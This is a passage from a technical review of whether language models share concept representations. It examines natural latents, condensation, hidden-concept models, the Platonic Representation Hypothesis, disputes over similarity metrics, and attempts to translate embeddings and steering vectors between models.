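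The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the agents already agree about the observables. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else, but they must divide this part of the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and give every combination of values the same probability. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small disagreements about the observables. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this loophole the "tiny mixtures problem". The permuted image classifiers exposed a similar weakness in linear identifiability. According to the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a version of the theorem based on Solomonoff induction does tolerate such disagreements. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that weighs every computable hypothesis, and trained language models are far from that ideal.

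Mediation also requires only that X₁ and X₂ be independent given the latent under each agent's own probabilities, not in the world. If Alice and Bob share a false belief about two observables, the theorem still applies, and they may share a natural latent that corresponds to nothing real. Inferring a real variable from a shared latent therefore depends on their shared predictions being accurate.

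An exact natural latent also can't contain any noise of its own, because each observable has to determine it. In a looser, "stochastic" version, each observable only has to be as informative about the latent as both together. This version fits more real cases but gives weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, but withdrew it because of a fatal flaw. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic Deterministic Natural Latent* reports numerical evidence for the conjecture but no proof.

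Wentworth and Lorell also give two informal arguments for expecting convergence. A predictor with limited capacity to pass information from one observable to another should favor the smallest sufficient summary, which is the natural latent where one exists. A system that must still work when any single input is lost should favor information that appears in all of them, which leads to the same variable. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a theorem about trained networks. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell cite the human-interpretable features found in networks and the success of merging separately trained networks, but they do not test whether those features are natural latents.

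### Concept directions and natural latents

Linear identifiability and translatability both start from agreement in predictions, but they lead to different conclusions.

| | Linear identifiability | Translatability of natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| What the models must agree on | The probability of every next token in every context | The joint distribution of the chosen observables |
| Further conditions | Embeddings and unembedding differences span the space | Both latents mediate, and one is also redundant |
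| Conclusion | An invertible linear map relates the embeddings | The natural latent is some function of the other latent |
| What remains open | Whether any direction mediates or is redundant | Whether a network encodes the latent, and along what shape |

A network need not represent a natural latent as a direction. If temperature is a natural latent, so are its logarithm and its cube, because each contains the same information. A network could represent temperature completely along a curve, although a linear probe might read it poorly. Naturality also does not select individual concepts from a combination, because if speed and temperature together form a natural latent, so does any invertible recoding of the pair. Chan and colleagues' problem of the arbitrary weighted sum therefore remains, although naturality rules out a sum that loses information needed for mediation.

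Conversely, a direction can be identifiable without being natural. An example is the direction shared by random product codes, if each code appears only once in a document and nothing else there reveals it.

The exact theorem yields nothing of interest when applied directly to embeddings. Under a model's own probabilities, f(x) mediates exactly between a context and the next token, because the model computes the token's probability from f(x) alone. Any variable that both the context and the next token determine must therefore be a function of f(x). But the output formula gives every token a positive probability in every context, so the only such variables are constants. The approximate version helps little, because the next token is often something like a comma, which carries almost no information about the topic or even the language. Longer continuations carry more information, but f(x)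 does not mediate between a context and a long continuation, because a standard language model also uses the vectors it computed at earlier positions to produce later tokens.

To show that a concept direction encodes a natural latent, researchers would have to specify the observables, such as the first and second halves of a document, and the distribution of documents. They would then need at least three measurements:

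- **Redundancy.** A probe reads the concept from each half separately. The readings must agree, and the uncertainty that either half leaves must be small compared with the concept's total uncertainty. Otherwise a concept that is almost always absent would pass.
- **Mediation.** Among documents with the same reading, the first half must carry almost no further information about the second.
- **Controls.** Random directions and arbitrary mixtures of concepts must do worse on the same tests.

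Most single concepts would fail the mediation condition. Suppose the two halves of each document share a language and a topic, each an independent, fair choice between two options, and that either half reveals both. The halves then share two bits of information. Language is perfectly redundant, but among documents in the same language, the topic still links the halves, so language leaves a mediation error of one bit. Only language and topic together form a natural latent. The halves of real documents also share names, styles and plots, so a natural latent for two halves of a novel would have to include nearly everything that carries over from the first half to the second.

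Language alone is still redundant, so it is a function of any latent that fully explains how the halves are related. Another agent with the same predictions and such a latent would have to represent the language somehow, even without a separate variable for it. That is an important part of what a believer in natural abstractions wants. For individual concepts, redundancy is therefore the easier condition to test and the more useful one. However, a commenter on *Natural Latents* notes that people often care about things that ordinary observations don't come close to determining.

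Nobody seems to have published these measurements for a concept direction in a language model. Mediation would be hard to measure because it requires estimating the probability of a long passage given only the value of a concept. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter who appears to be one of its two authors warns that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions and language. The theorems make shared directions less surprising, but they do not yet show that any particular direction is a natural abstraction.

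### Condensation

A single natural latent poorly describes data in which different observations share different information. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation also reduces the amount of information, but sorts it so that answering a typical question requires only a small part.

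For example, suppose three passages share a language, and only the first two share a topic. Language and topic take one bit each, and each passage has five more bits of unique detail. A condensed description attaches the language to all three passages and the topic to the first two. Describing the third passage then requires only the language and the passage's unique detail, which total six bits, exactly the passage's entropy. If a model merged language and topic into a single latent, the same description would take seven bits, including an irrelevant one about the topic. The theory scores a description this way for every subset of the observations, and a perfect condensation achieves the minimum for all subsets at once.

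In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain Eisenstat's agreement theorem. If two condensations of the same observables are both perfect, each latent in one is a function of the latents in the other that are attached to the same subset of observables and to larger subsets containing it. The agreement of two natural latents is the special case with one latent for all the observables. A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, where some information may leak into neighboring latents.

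Condensation partly answers the problem of discreteness. It separates two quantities into different concepts if they affect different sets of observations, but merges them into one latent if they affect exactly the same set. For example, it would separate a gear's speed from the workshop's temperature if some observations depended on only one of them.

A model can predict well without producing a condensation. Gillen and Chiang consider 36 points that fall into four clusters, arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model does with tokens, scores perfectly on the full sequence but very badly on most subsets, because describing a late point requires all the points before it. A model with separate variables for groups, clusters and shapes scores much better across subsets, but not perfectly, because one point does not reveal exactly where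 its cluster's center is. Perfect condensation requires any single observation to determine every latent variable that affects it, and a single word seldom determines a topic or an author's intention.

### Models in which hidden concepts generate the text

Liu and colleagues start from an explicit account of how text arises. Hidden concepts c, each with a finite number of values, generate both a context x and the next token y:

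p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c), summed over all combinations of concept values

The concepts may influence one another in any pattern without cycles, and they need not all be recoverable from the text. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the concepts mediate between the context and the next token.

The main theorem is that, under further conditions, the embedding is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context:

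f(x) ≈ A [log p(c|x)] + b

The bracket stands for a long list with one entry for each combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The proof has four steps:

1. For any combination c, Bayes's rule gives log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y).
2. Average both sides over c, weighting each combination by p(c|y). The left side does not change. The first term on the right becomes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities in the list, the second becomes a constant for the token y, and the third is a remainder.
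3. Subtract the same equation for a reference token. The left side becomes the dot product of f(x) with an unembedding difference.
4. Do this for d tokens with independent differences and invert the matrix of differences, just as in the proof of linear identifiability.

If the remainder is negligible, each concept has a direction in the embedding space. When two contexts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, such as whether the text is in French, and each context makes its concepts almost certain, only the log-probabilities for French change appreciably. The embeddings therefore differ along a direction that A determines. This direction is the same for every such pair, and adding a vector along it amounts to changing the evidence for French.

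The theorem does not imply that one can recover the concepts from the embedding. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, while an embedding in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 entries. The matrix A must therefore discard most of the differences between lists of probabilities. Liu and colleagues obtain the result about linear probes by assuming that a suitable classifier succeeds, which is possible only if the embedding keeps the relevant information.

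#### The conditions on the remainder

Liu and colleagues assume that the context and next token together make one combination of concepts nearly certain, with the total probability of all other combinations, ε, approaching zero. They also assume that p(c|y) changes very little across the chosen tokens. This second assumption is nearly the opposite of redundancy, because if each token determined the concepts, two tokens could satisfy it only by determining the same combination.

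A third requirement, the coverage condition, concerns the probabilities of the concepts given both context and token. Replacing a chosen token with the reference token must change the logarithm of each of these probabilities by at most δ, and δ must also approach zero. Liu and colleagues call this condition mild, but it is very restrictive if it applies to every combination of concepts, as it does in their formula. Suppose the tokens are "the" and "le", that "the" is 1,000 times as likely as "le" when the text is in English, and that the reverse holds in French. By Bayes's rule, δ must then be at least log 1,000, or about 6.9. It can be near zero only if the relative odds of the chosen tokens barely depend on the concepts, and hence barely vary between contexts. Because these odds determine the embedding when the unembeddings are fixed, all contexts would then have nearly the same embedding,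 and the approximation would be true but uninformative.

Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying only to combinations relevant to the context and tokens, which would be more reasonable, but their proof averages over every combination in which the reference token can occur. The theorem suggests an attractive reason why concepts might have directions, but its approximate version probably needs different conditions to explain the directions in real models.

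#### Tests on simulated data and language models

Liu and colleagues simulated data from three hidden yes-or-no variables linked in a chain, so they knew the variables' true values. They then trained a small network to predict a missing observation from the others. With more observations, the hidden variables were easier to infer, and a linear classifier on the network's representation recovered them more accurately. Accuracy also held up with four to eight hidden variables and with denser links between them. These experiments support the general picture, but the data had the assumed structure by design.

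Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate the main theorem directly on real text, because the hidden variables are unknown. They instead test whether the difference vector for a concept aligns with the weights of a linear probe for the same concept, as the theorem implies. They use Park and colleagues' 27 concepts and compare every difference vector with every probe, after scaling each to length one. If the theory is right, the resulting 27 × 27 table should have values near 1 on the diagonal and lower values elsewhere.

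This pattern appeared in Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion, and models from the Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Liu and colleagues also computed the difference vectors from half of the word pairs and trained the probes on the other half. The diagonal remained visible, but disappeared when they shuffled the labels. Eight new contrasts, including "good" against "bad" and "authentic" against "fake", gave a similar but noisier pattern in Pythia models.

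The alignment on separate halves is good evidence that the directions generalize across word pairs. The low values off the diagonal are weaker evidence, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The alignment doesn't favor hidden concepts over rival explanations, because Park and colleagues derived the link between word differences and probes without a model of how concepts generate text.

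In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether concepts can be found without labels. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned set, on three Pythia models. For each of the 27 concepts, they found the feature that best matched the output of a supervised probe. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the type of autoencoder. The best type scored 0.90 for the colors of things, 0.60 for small versus big, and 0.51 for things and their parts, the relation that also failed in Park and colleagues' experiment. It scored 0.995 for pronouns and possessives, but that concept has only four word pairs, and with 32,768 features to choose from, a close match could easily arise by chance.

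Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions on the remainder. They trained probes for the 27 concepts, scaled the outputs to sum to one and used them as a proxy for the concepts' probabilities. These probabilities differed from those of a reference concept by a total variation distance of 0.08 to 0.29. Multiplying the distances by |log ε| gave values below 0.09, which they interpret as a negligible remainder. But the theorem needs ε close to zero, and their estimate of ε was 0.75 even among the contexts where the probabilities were most concentrated. The products were small largely because |log ε| is small when ε is near one. With ε at 0.01, the same distances would give products from about 0.35 to 1.35.

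The high estimate does not refute the theorem either. A text can be both French and plural, but scaling the outputs to add up to one treats the 27 concepts as mutually exclusive, which makes each look uncertain. The check therefore does not show whether real text meets the conditions.

#### Why the theorem cannot show that hidden concepts exist

Even if the conditions held, the theorem would still assume that hidden concepts generate the text, and its formula for p(x, y) does not restrict what those concepts are. Any distribution over contexts and next tokens fits the formula if, for instance, the hidden "concept" is the next token itself. The context and the token are then independent given the concept, the concept is certain given the token, and the remainder in the proof is exactly zero. In this case the theorem reduces to the claim that embeddings are a linear function of the log-probabilities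 of next tokens, which already follows from the output formula and the diversity condition. The theorem gives no reason to prefer concepts such as "French" or "female" to this trivial choice. The connection to human concepts comes from the word pairs that the experimenters select.

Liu and colleagues can reply that scientists often postulate unobserved causes and judge them by their consequences. Their model predicts that differences, probes and interventions will all involve the same directions, and the experiments could have contradicted this. This is a fair defense of the model as a hypothesis, but it would be stronger if hidden concepts predicted something that word statistics alone do not. For example, one could train language models on artificial text generated from known concepts and check whether the models recover those concepts rather than other variables that predict the text equally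 well. The simulations are a partial test of this kind, but they use small networks and a handful of variables.

Liu and colleagues also argue that language models imitate the human world model, a compressed account of the world that people use to think, rather than the world itself. They point out that people take in roughly a billion bits of sensory information per second but act on only about ten, and that numbers are mental tools, not objects in nature. On this view, the variables behind the text are in the minds of its writers. Recovering them would support step 4 only if the writers' concepts reflect the structure of the world. That condition is the human-compatibility part of Wentworth's hypothesis, and no theorem about text alone can establish it.

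## Comparisons of independently trained models

Step 2 of the argument is that separately trained models share concept directions. The identifiability theorems guarantee this only when models make identical or almost identical predictions, so researchers have to compare the vectors of real models directly. Most studies test the broader claim that two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Fewer translate vectors from one model into another, and fewer still translate the vector of a single concept.

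### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence. It proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the things that cast them.

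Huh and colleagues measured convergence by neighbor overlap. For each input, one lists the k other inputs whose vectors are nearest to its own in the first model, makes the same list for the second model, and computes the fraction of entries the lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. The two models' vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and the models may take different kinds of input, provided the inputs come in pairs, such as a picture and its caption.

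Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely in which items they placed near each other. Longer, more detailed captions also increased the match. CLIP models, which are trained on images and text together, matched language models more closely than other vision models did.

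However, the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16. With lists of ten neighbors and 1,024 pairs, the setup that later replications used, the two lists share 1.6 items on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

They suggest three pressures toward convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if one exists, and deep networks favor simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world, which concerns contrastive learners, models that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. The dot product of two vectors in an ideal learner of this kind equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual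 information of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, images and texts have the same probabilities. A model trained on images and one trained on texts then learn the same dot products, up to a constant.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out that the PMI table covers billions of items, so it would need a low rank to fit vectors with a few thousand entries, and they know of no evidence that its rank is low. They also find it unclear how the result applies to language models, which are not contrastive learners. The proof therefore describes one way convergence could happen,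 and the evidence that it does happen must come from the measurements.

### How two similarity scores can disagree

Besides neighbor overlap, the most common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, one subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors and tabulates the dot products between every pair of inputs. CKA treats each model's table as one long vector and is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the tables are proportional. CKA depends on all the distances between inputs, whereas neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are closest.

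A toy example shows how far the two can diverge. If each model's vectors have only one entry, CKA is the squared correlation between the models' entries.

| | cat | dog | horse | cow | car | van | bus | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 24 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 23 | 24 |

Models A and B have a CKA of 0.98 because both put the animals far from the vehicles. But their neighbor overlap for k = 1 is zero, because no word has the same nearest neighbor in both. For example, the nearest neighbor of "cat" is "dog" in A and "horse" in B. Models A and C have an overlap of 1 because every close pair is the same, but their CKA is only 0.09 because C puts horses and cows next to buses.

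Neither score directly tests the kind of sharing that the identifiability theorems describe. Rotating a model's vectors or scaling them all equally leaves both scores unchanged, but stretching the space in one direction and shrinking it in another can change them. Distribution-equivalent models may differ by this kind of stretching, so they could score poorly on both. A high score is not conclusive either, because one large division among the inputs, such as animals versus vehicles, can produce a high CKA between models that share no finer concepts.

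### Chance agreement and the dispute over global convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can appear more similar for two reasons unrelated to what the models learned. The first is width. When vectors have many more entries than there are inputs, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. Each model's table of dot products then has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. For purely random vectors with d entries and n inputs, CKA is about d/(d + n), which is 0.89 when d is eight times n, the highest ratio among the pairs of language and vision models they compared. The chance level of neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

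The second reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 32-layer models give 1,024, so the deeper pair has more opportunities for a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the images and rerunning the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set a threshold τ at the score that only about 5% of these reruns exceed. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise, it is zero. For example, an original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

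Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which also depends on the whole arrangement, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbor overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Models did not agree on the distances between close neighbors. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

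The original evidence still holds after this correction, since Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbor overlap and found only a very weak trend with CKA. But the correction undermines the stronger interpretation that models are converging on one overall geometry.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a genuine trend. The threshold comes from whichever pair of layers scores highest after shuffling, which need not be the pair that scored highest on the real data. If larger models have some layers whose vectors vary in many directions, the threshold rises with model size even when the layers that match have a low chance level. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues predicted the drop from features of the individual models, which suggests that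 calibration caused it. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, since a trend that keeps its sign may still be weak.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing CKA with neighbor overlap cannot show which property matters, because CKA is both global and sensitive to distances, while neighbor overlap is neither. The paper introduces a global measure that does not compare distances. It is the fraction of links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. After calibration, this overlap generally rose with model capability,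 as neighbor overlap did. When the lengths of shared links also had to match, both measures fell and the trends flattened.

However, every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbor. Models A and C in the toy example have very different overall arrangements, but they share four of their seven tree links, and all four join nearest neighbors. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared links in real pairs of language and vision models. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they had no established trend with size. The tree overlap is therefore weak evidence of global agreement.

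The requirement on distances is also severe. You et al. multiply each shared link by a weight that depends on the ratio of its lengths in the two models and on a strictness parameter. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, the weight is 0.91 at the tolerant setting but 0.00007 at the moderate one. Almost any noise in the distances would flatten a trend under that rule.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbor overlap collapses on much larger sets of images and captions unless the number of neighbors compared grows in proportion, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to scale. A dog picture's ten nearest neighbors might all be dogs in a set of a thousand pictures, but all brown dogs on beaches in a set of a million, so the larger set tests a finer distinction. On either account, models'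 representations match better on broad similarities than on fine ones.

Disagreement on distances matters less for step 2 than it may seem, since even models that make identical predictions can have different distances. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Whether two runs of these networks agree on distances depends on the training procedure, because the part that reconstructs the data can undo any invertible stretching of the compressed version. Models can share concept directions without sharing distances, so studies that allow for a linear map between models or compare individual features give more useful evidence.

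### Untrained models can look more alike than trained ones

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found lower similarity scores between trained language models than between untrained ones. Training should raise these scores if they reflect what models learn about the world. The study compared 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, using the vector at the last token of each problem. The average CKA across the 91 pairs was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for the same architectures with random weights. Neighbor overlap was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. Chance-level neighbor overlap here is below 0.01, so width alone can't explain the result.

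Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and become less so during training, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and the shared statistics of text. But an untrained network still preserves many of the differences between its inputs. Two problems that share many words are likely to get similar vectors in any random network, so the same pairs of problems will be similar in two random networks. Training may replace this superficial similarity with features useful for prediction, some of which differ between models.

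A smaller experiment gives this explanation some support. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B, a standard language model, with FLAN-T5-base, whose encoder processes text in both directions. The inputs were pairs of related words and synonyms with dissimilar spellings.

| Study and measure | Trained | Untrained |
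|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Usama and Chang, neighbor overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, neighbor overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The studies agree on CKA but not on neighbor overlap. This difference would be expected if untrained networks have similar representations mainly because their inputs share words, since the word pairs had few words in common. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the inverted CKA scores to a few very large values in trained models, which dominate the dot products. The experiment covers only one pair of models and 24 pairs of words, so it can't settle the matter.

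Usama and Chang also report that models are more alike on problems that most of them get wrong (0.897) than on those that most get right (0.830), although mathematics problems show the opposite pattern. Similarity was 0.875 in layers before the point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in layers after it. These figures suggest that agreement is weakest near the output, where the identifiability theorems apply. However, in another analysis they report 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. In GPT-2, Roeder and colleagues found that the final embeddings were the most similar, using a measure that allows for any linear map.

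The untrained baseline is good evidence that a raw similarity score is a poor measure of learned concepts, but much weaker evidence that trained models lack shared concepts. This is because an untrained model can score highly without having any direction that predicts, for example, whether the next word will be plural.

### Comparing features instead of whole arrangements

Bangachev and colleagues connect the Platonic hypothesis to linear representation. In their account, each object has a small set of attributes, and a model's vector for the object is approximately a sum of attribute directions, each scaled by a strength, plus noise. Which object has which attributes is the same across models, but the directions, strengths and noise may differ. This would explain why models agree on an object's neighbors, which tend to share many of its attributes, without agreeing on distances.

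To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues used text, image, multimodal and language models to produce 30 representations of captioned photographs, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. Neighbor overlap was higher for the resulting features than for the original vectors in most pairs, especially when one model used images and the other text. They also matched the features of each pair of models one to one. The correlation between matched features exceeded the average for shuffled objects by thousands of standard deviations.

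The second result rules out chance but does not show that the correlation is high, because shuffled scores vary little in a large sample. The first may have another explanation, because just subtracting the average vector raised the overlap for every pair of models. Bangachev and colleagues discarded features active on more than 10% of the inputs, which may remove much of the same common component.

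Some of the disagreement between models appears to be noise. Text models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, and the loss of agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency, which is also how sampling error shrinks as a sample grows. The pattern held within single parts of speech. If it is general, models trained on more text should agree more, at least about words that are rare in current training data.

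### Translating vectors without paired examples

A similarity score between two models can be high because of a few broad divisions among the inputs. Translating one model's vectors into another's is a more demanding test, because it requires finding the right vector for each input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that does this without any examples of matching vectors. It applies to text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings have nearby vectors.

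The method uses a million vectors from one model and a million from another, for different passages. Networks convert each model's vectors into a common space and from there into either model's space. Training imposes four requirements:

- A separate network, the discriminator, should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones.
- Converting a vector into the common space and back to its own space should recover it.
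- Translating a vector into the other model's space and back should also recover it.
- The dot products between passages should be the same before and after translation.

Together, these requirements mean fitting one cloud of points onto another by its shape. If the clouds were perfectly round, any rotation would fit equally well and the method could not find the right one. The method therefore depends on both clouds having the same irregularities.

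Jha and colleagues tested the translators on batches of 8,192 new passages. For models built on different pretrained networks, the vector closest to the translation was the target model's own vector for the same passage 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the rate was zero. The average cosine similarity between translations and their targets was 0.74 to 0.87, but this measure is a poor guide to how many matches are correct. On one pair of models, a baseline that matched sets of vectors reached 0.85 without finding any correct matches, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and found 95% of them.

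Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, share the BERT architecture. Their vectors for the same passage matched 99% to 100% of the time without translation, which would be very unlikely if the models had started from independent random weights. These pairs therefore provide little evidence about convergence.

The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, and on medical records the match rate between models with different pretrained networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several random starts. In one pair of models, the match rate fell from 91% to zero when they removed either the requirement on dot products or the one on translating back.

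These results are strong evidence that text-embedding models share detailed structure, because the translator was trained without paired examples. They are less informative about concept directions, because the translator is nonlinear and could turn a straight line in one space into a curve in the other. In the closest thing to a test of concepts, Jha and colleagues translated the vector of a tweet and looked for the nearest topic name in the second model's space. This gave a correct topic 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as using a single model for both tweet and topic. For diseases in medical records, one of the ten nearest names was correct 9% to 90% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% within one model.

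#### Translation and matching concepts

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, show that good translation between models does not imply matching concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models, varied what the training required, and computed two scores. The translation score measures how well one model's vectors can be converted into another's, and the concept score measures whether corresponding features represent the same thing in both.

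| Requirement during training | Translation score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond reconstructing each model's vectors | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Accurate translation of paired images | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Same features for paired images | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, for paired images | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, but matching only the overall distributions | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, with pairs for 1% of the images | 0.73 | 0.80 |

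In a separate test, people identified matching features more often when the alignment score was high, so the scores probably measure something real. The second row matters most for natural abstractions. A translator can preserve all the information in a representation while dividing it into features differently. This is the same problem as that of arbitrary weighted sums.

Matching the overall distributions did no better than having no requirement. Vec2vec works without pairs, but it also failed without its requirement on dot products, so matching distributions alone may be insufficient in both cases. The success of training with 1% of pairs shows that the models have features that can correspond, but also that people had to supply some of the correspondence.

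### Carrying a concept vector from one model to another

The most direct test of step 2 is to take a concept's vector from one model, convert it with a map fitted on other material, and check whether it has the same effect in a second model. The map is needed because each model has its own coordinates. Without one, an empathy direction from one model was almost useless in another.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear transformation to transfer steering vectors between language models. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's internal vectors to push its output toward a concept. Huang and colleagues report that the transformed vectors control the behavior of a range of language models, that the transformation generalizes across concepts, and that vectors from smaller models can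 steer larger ones.

The most important result here is that the map generalizes across concepts. A linear map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, enough to fit a modest set of concept vectors even if the models had nothing in common. If the map also works for concepts it was not fitted to, it must reflect a shared arrangement. This is evidence that the directions correspond, but not that they have a special role in either model, because a linear map also takes every weighted sum of those directions to the same weighted sum of their counterparts.

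*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares vectors for individual words in language and vision models. It assigns each word the internal vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, at that point or later. For image classifiers, it uses classes instead of words. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of the words, mostly aligns the vectors of different models. The identifiability theorems would lead one to expect only a general linear map, even between models with identical predictions. A rotation is a stronger result because it also preserves angles and lengths.

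The study also took a word's vector from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to a vision–language model's representation of one image region. This changed which object the model reported in that region but not elsewhere, so the vector has a similar effect in both models. However, the vision–language model answers in words and has also learned from text, and people chose the image classifiers' classes. The result is good evidence for shared directions among systems that use human vocabulary, but it leaves open whether a system without that vocabulary would have them.

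#### Failures that depend on architecture

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether similar representations are enough for one model's internal state to influence another. A small network learned to convert one model's vectors for whole questions into another's. It then had to match each converted vector to the right question among 20. It succeeded 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs of standard language models, but only 5% of the time from Qwen2 to the FLAN-T5 encoder, which is the rate expected by chance.

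The next experiment inserted a converted vector into the second model while it generated text, then checked whether the output resembled the original question more than it resembled the other 19.

| From | To | Finding the right question | Influencing the output | Influence of a wrong question's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
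| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair met the criterion that Cárdenas Piepereit had set in advance, and it did so narrowly, with seven successes in 30 trials (23.3%, p = 0.047). Even the successes matched the source questions only loosely. For example, after receiving the vector for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. The failures with Mistral show that a good map between two models' vectors can still fail to control the second model. Mistral may still have the relevant directions, since the choice of layer, the compression of its weights or its size might explain the failures.

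Huang and colleagues transfer vectors for general concepts, whereas Cárdenas Piepereit transfers the state produced by one particular question, which contains much more detail. Broad concepts may well be easier to transfer, just as broad similarities are more consistent across models than fine ones.

### How much training data the models share

Most of these comparisons vary the architecture and the developer more than the data. Li and colleagues (2025) identify overlap between datasets and tasks as a cause of representational similarity. Usama and Chang cite this work but do not measure the overlap among their own models. Gröger and colleagues tested language models from three families, one of which, OpenLLaMA, is an open reproduction of another, LLaMA. Jha and colleagues gave their translators separate passages from the two models, but the passages came from one collection, and the embedding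 models may have learned from many of the same documents.

Bangachev and colleagues looked for properties that predict how similar two models are. Pairs were more similar when the smaller of their two training sets was larger, and when both models were recent. The data result is equally consistent with more data reducing noise and with the models sharing training data, since two models that were each trained on a large part of the internet must have many of the same pages in their training sets.

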